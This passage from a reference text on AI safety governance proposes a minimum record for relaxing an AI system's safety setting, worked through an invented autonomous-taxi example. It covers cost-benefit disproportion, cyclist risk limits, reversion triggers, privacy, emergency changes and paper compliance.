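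AI deployers could copy this distinction between a temporary exception and a permanent change. But the hospital rules focus on who has the authority to change a setting. They don't require anyone to estimate how many emergencies a wider alarm range will miss, or to compare that harm with the benefit of fewer false alarms. That benefit is considerable, because staff who hear constant false alarms start to ignore real ones.

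### A minimum record for a relaxation

The record below is this reference's own synthesis, and no law or standard prescribes it. It covers the proposed move from setting 3 to setting 4 in the taxi example, with invented details where the example gave none.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Old and new setting | 3 to 4, for all taxis at all hours |
| Person and authority | The head of operations proposes the change and owns the risk. The safety director decides under powers from the board. An outside assessor checks the figures. |
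| Reason | Lower costs. No new evidence that the risk has fallen. |
| Expected harm | 0.5 more deaths a year (from 0.7 to 1.2), valued at £1.0m |
| Expected saving | £2.5m a year |
| Disproportion factor and baseline | The ratio is 2.5, measured one step at a time. The regulator's factor is 3. |
| Who bears the risk | Passengers and people on the streets. For the most exposed cyclist, the yearly risk of death rises from 1 in 14,300 to 1 in 8,300. |
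| Evidence | Two years of crash records at setting 3, and simulations only at setting 4. The forecast could be wrong by a factor of two. |
| Review date | Three months after the change |
| Conditions for reverting | More than 85 minor-injury collisions in a quarter, or any death that the bolder setting may have contributed to |
| Decision | Refusal |

The record lists three grounds for refusal. The saving is 2.5 times the value of the lives lost, which is below the regulator's factor of 3 for gross disproportion. The cyclist's risk would exceed the tolerability limit of 1 in 10,000. The only reason for the change is to save money. If the regulator's factor were 2, the first ground would no longer apply, but the other two would remain.

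New evidence could reverse the decision. Suppose a better sensor cuts deaths to 0.5 a year at setting 3 and 0.65 at setting 4. Moving to setting 4 would then add 0.15 deaths a year, valued at £300,000, and still save £2.5 million, or 8.3 times as much. The cyclist's risk would be about 1 in 15,400, which is within the limit and lower than before the new sensor. The safety director could approve the move and record the sensor tests as the reason.

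The condition for reverting uses minor injuries because deaths are too rare to give a timely warning. Suppose setting 3 leads to 40 minor-injury collisions a quarter. If these rise by the same proportion as deaths in the original forecast, setting 4 would lead to about 69. If that forecast were right, a quarter would have more than 85 only about 3% of the time, so a count that high would be a good sign that the forecast was too low.

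The entry on authority should name more than one person. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) studies a similar requirement, under which developers of the most capable AI models have to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. In the taxi company, the person whose budget gains £2.5 million shouldn't also confirm the estimate of deaths.

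A record like this would also help a court. In New York, it could show whether the deployer was "actually aware" of the safeguard it gave up. In Europe, a claimant with a plausible case could ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the record. If the defendant failed to comply, the court would presume that its product was defective.

### Cost, privacy and paper compliance

A record that takes a safety engineer ten days at £500 a day would cost £5,000, which is trivial next to £2.5 million a year, but the same work would be a serious burden for a small clinic. The developer should therefore supply the expected harm at each setting, so that the clinic only has to add its own patient numbers and reasons. A full record is worth making only when relaxing a setting puts other people at risk. When someone makes a system stricter, an automatic log entry is enough unless the extra caution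 could hurt people. If passengers can choose between driving profiles, one record can cover all of them.

Some changes are too urgent to document first, such as lowering the facial recognition threshold in Suffolk just after a terrorist attack. The authorising officer could make the change at once and complete the record within a day. The old threshold would return automatically after 48 hours unless someone senior renewed the change.

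Privacy is a reason to keep the record separate from the system's ordinary logs. Those logs may contain faces, medical details or private messages, and keeping them for ten years would create a new danger. The record of a setting doesn't have to include any of that. It does identify employees, but most readers would need only a job title and staff number, and investigators could get the name. Someone who changes the target on their own insulin pump shouldn't have to justify it to anyone, because the choice is medical information and the risk is mostly theirs.

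Paper compliance is harder to prevent. A manager who has already decided on setting 4 can find an estimate that supports it, and a busy director may sign without reading. Requiring the record before the change helps a little, but requiring it to include a forecast helps more, because an inspector can later compare the 69 expected collisions with the number that happened. A company whose forecasts are always too low is either careless or dishonest. The system should also return to the safer setting on the review date unless someone renews the change.

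Lawyers may still advise companies to write as little as possible, because a frank warning can help the other side, as the brochure in *Passante* shows. If the record were voluntary, the most candid companies would give claimants the most evidence. Legislators could reduce this problem by making the record compulsory and having courts presume that a relaxation was unjustified if the company can't produce a record of it. A company would then usually be safer with an honest record than with none, though it would still be tempted to write a bland one.
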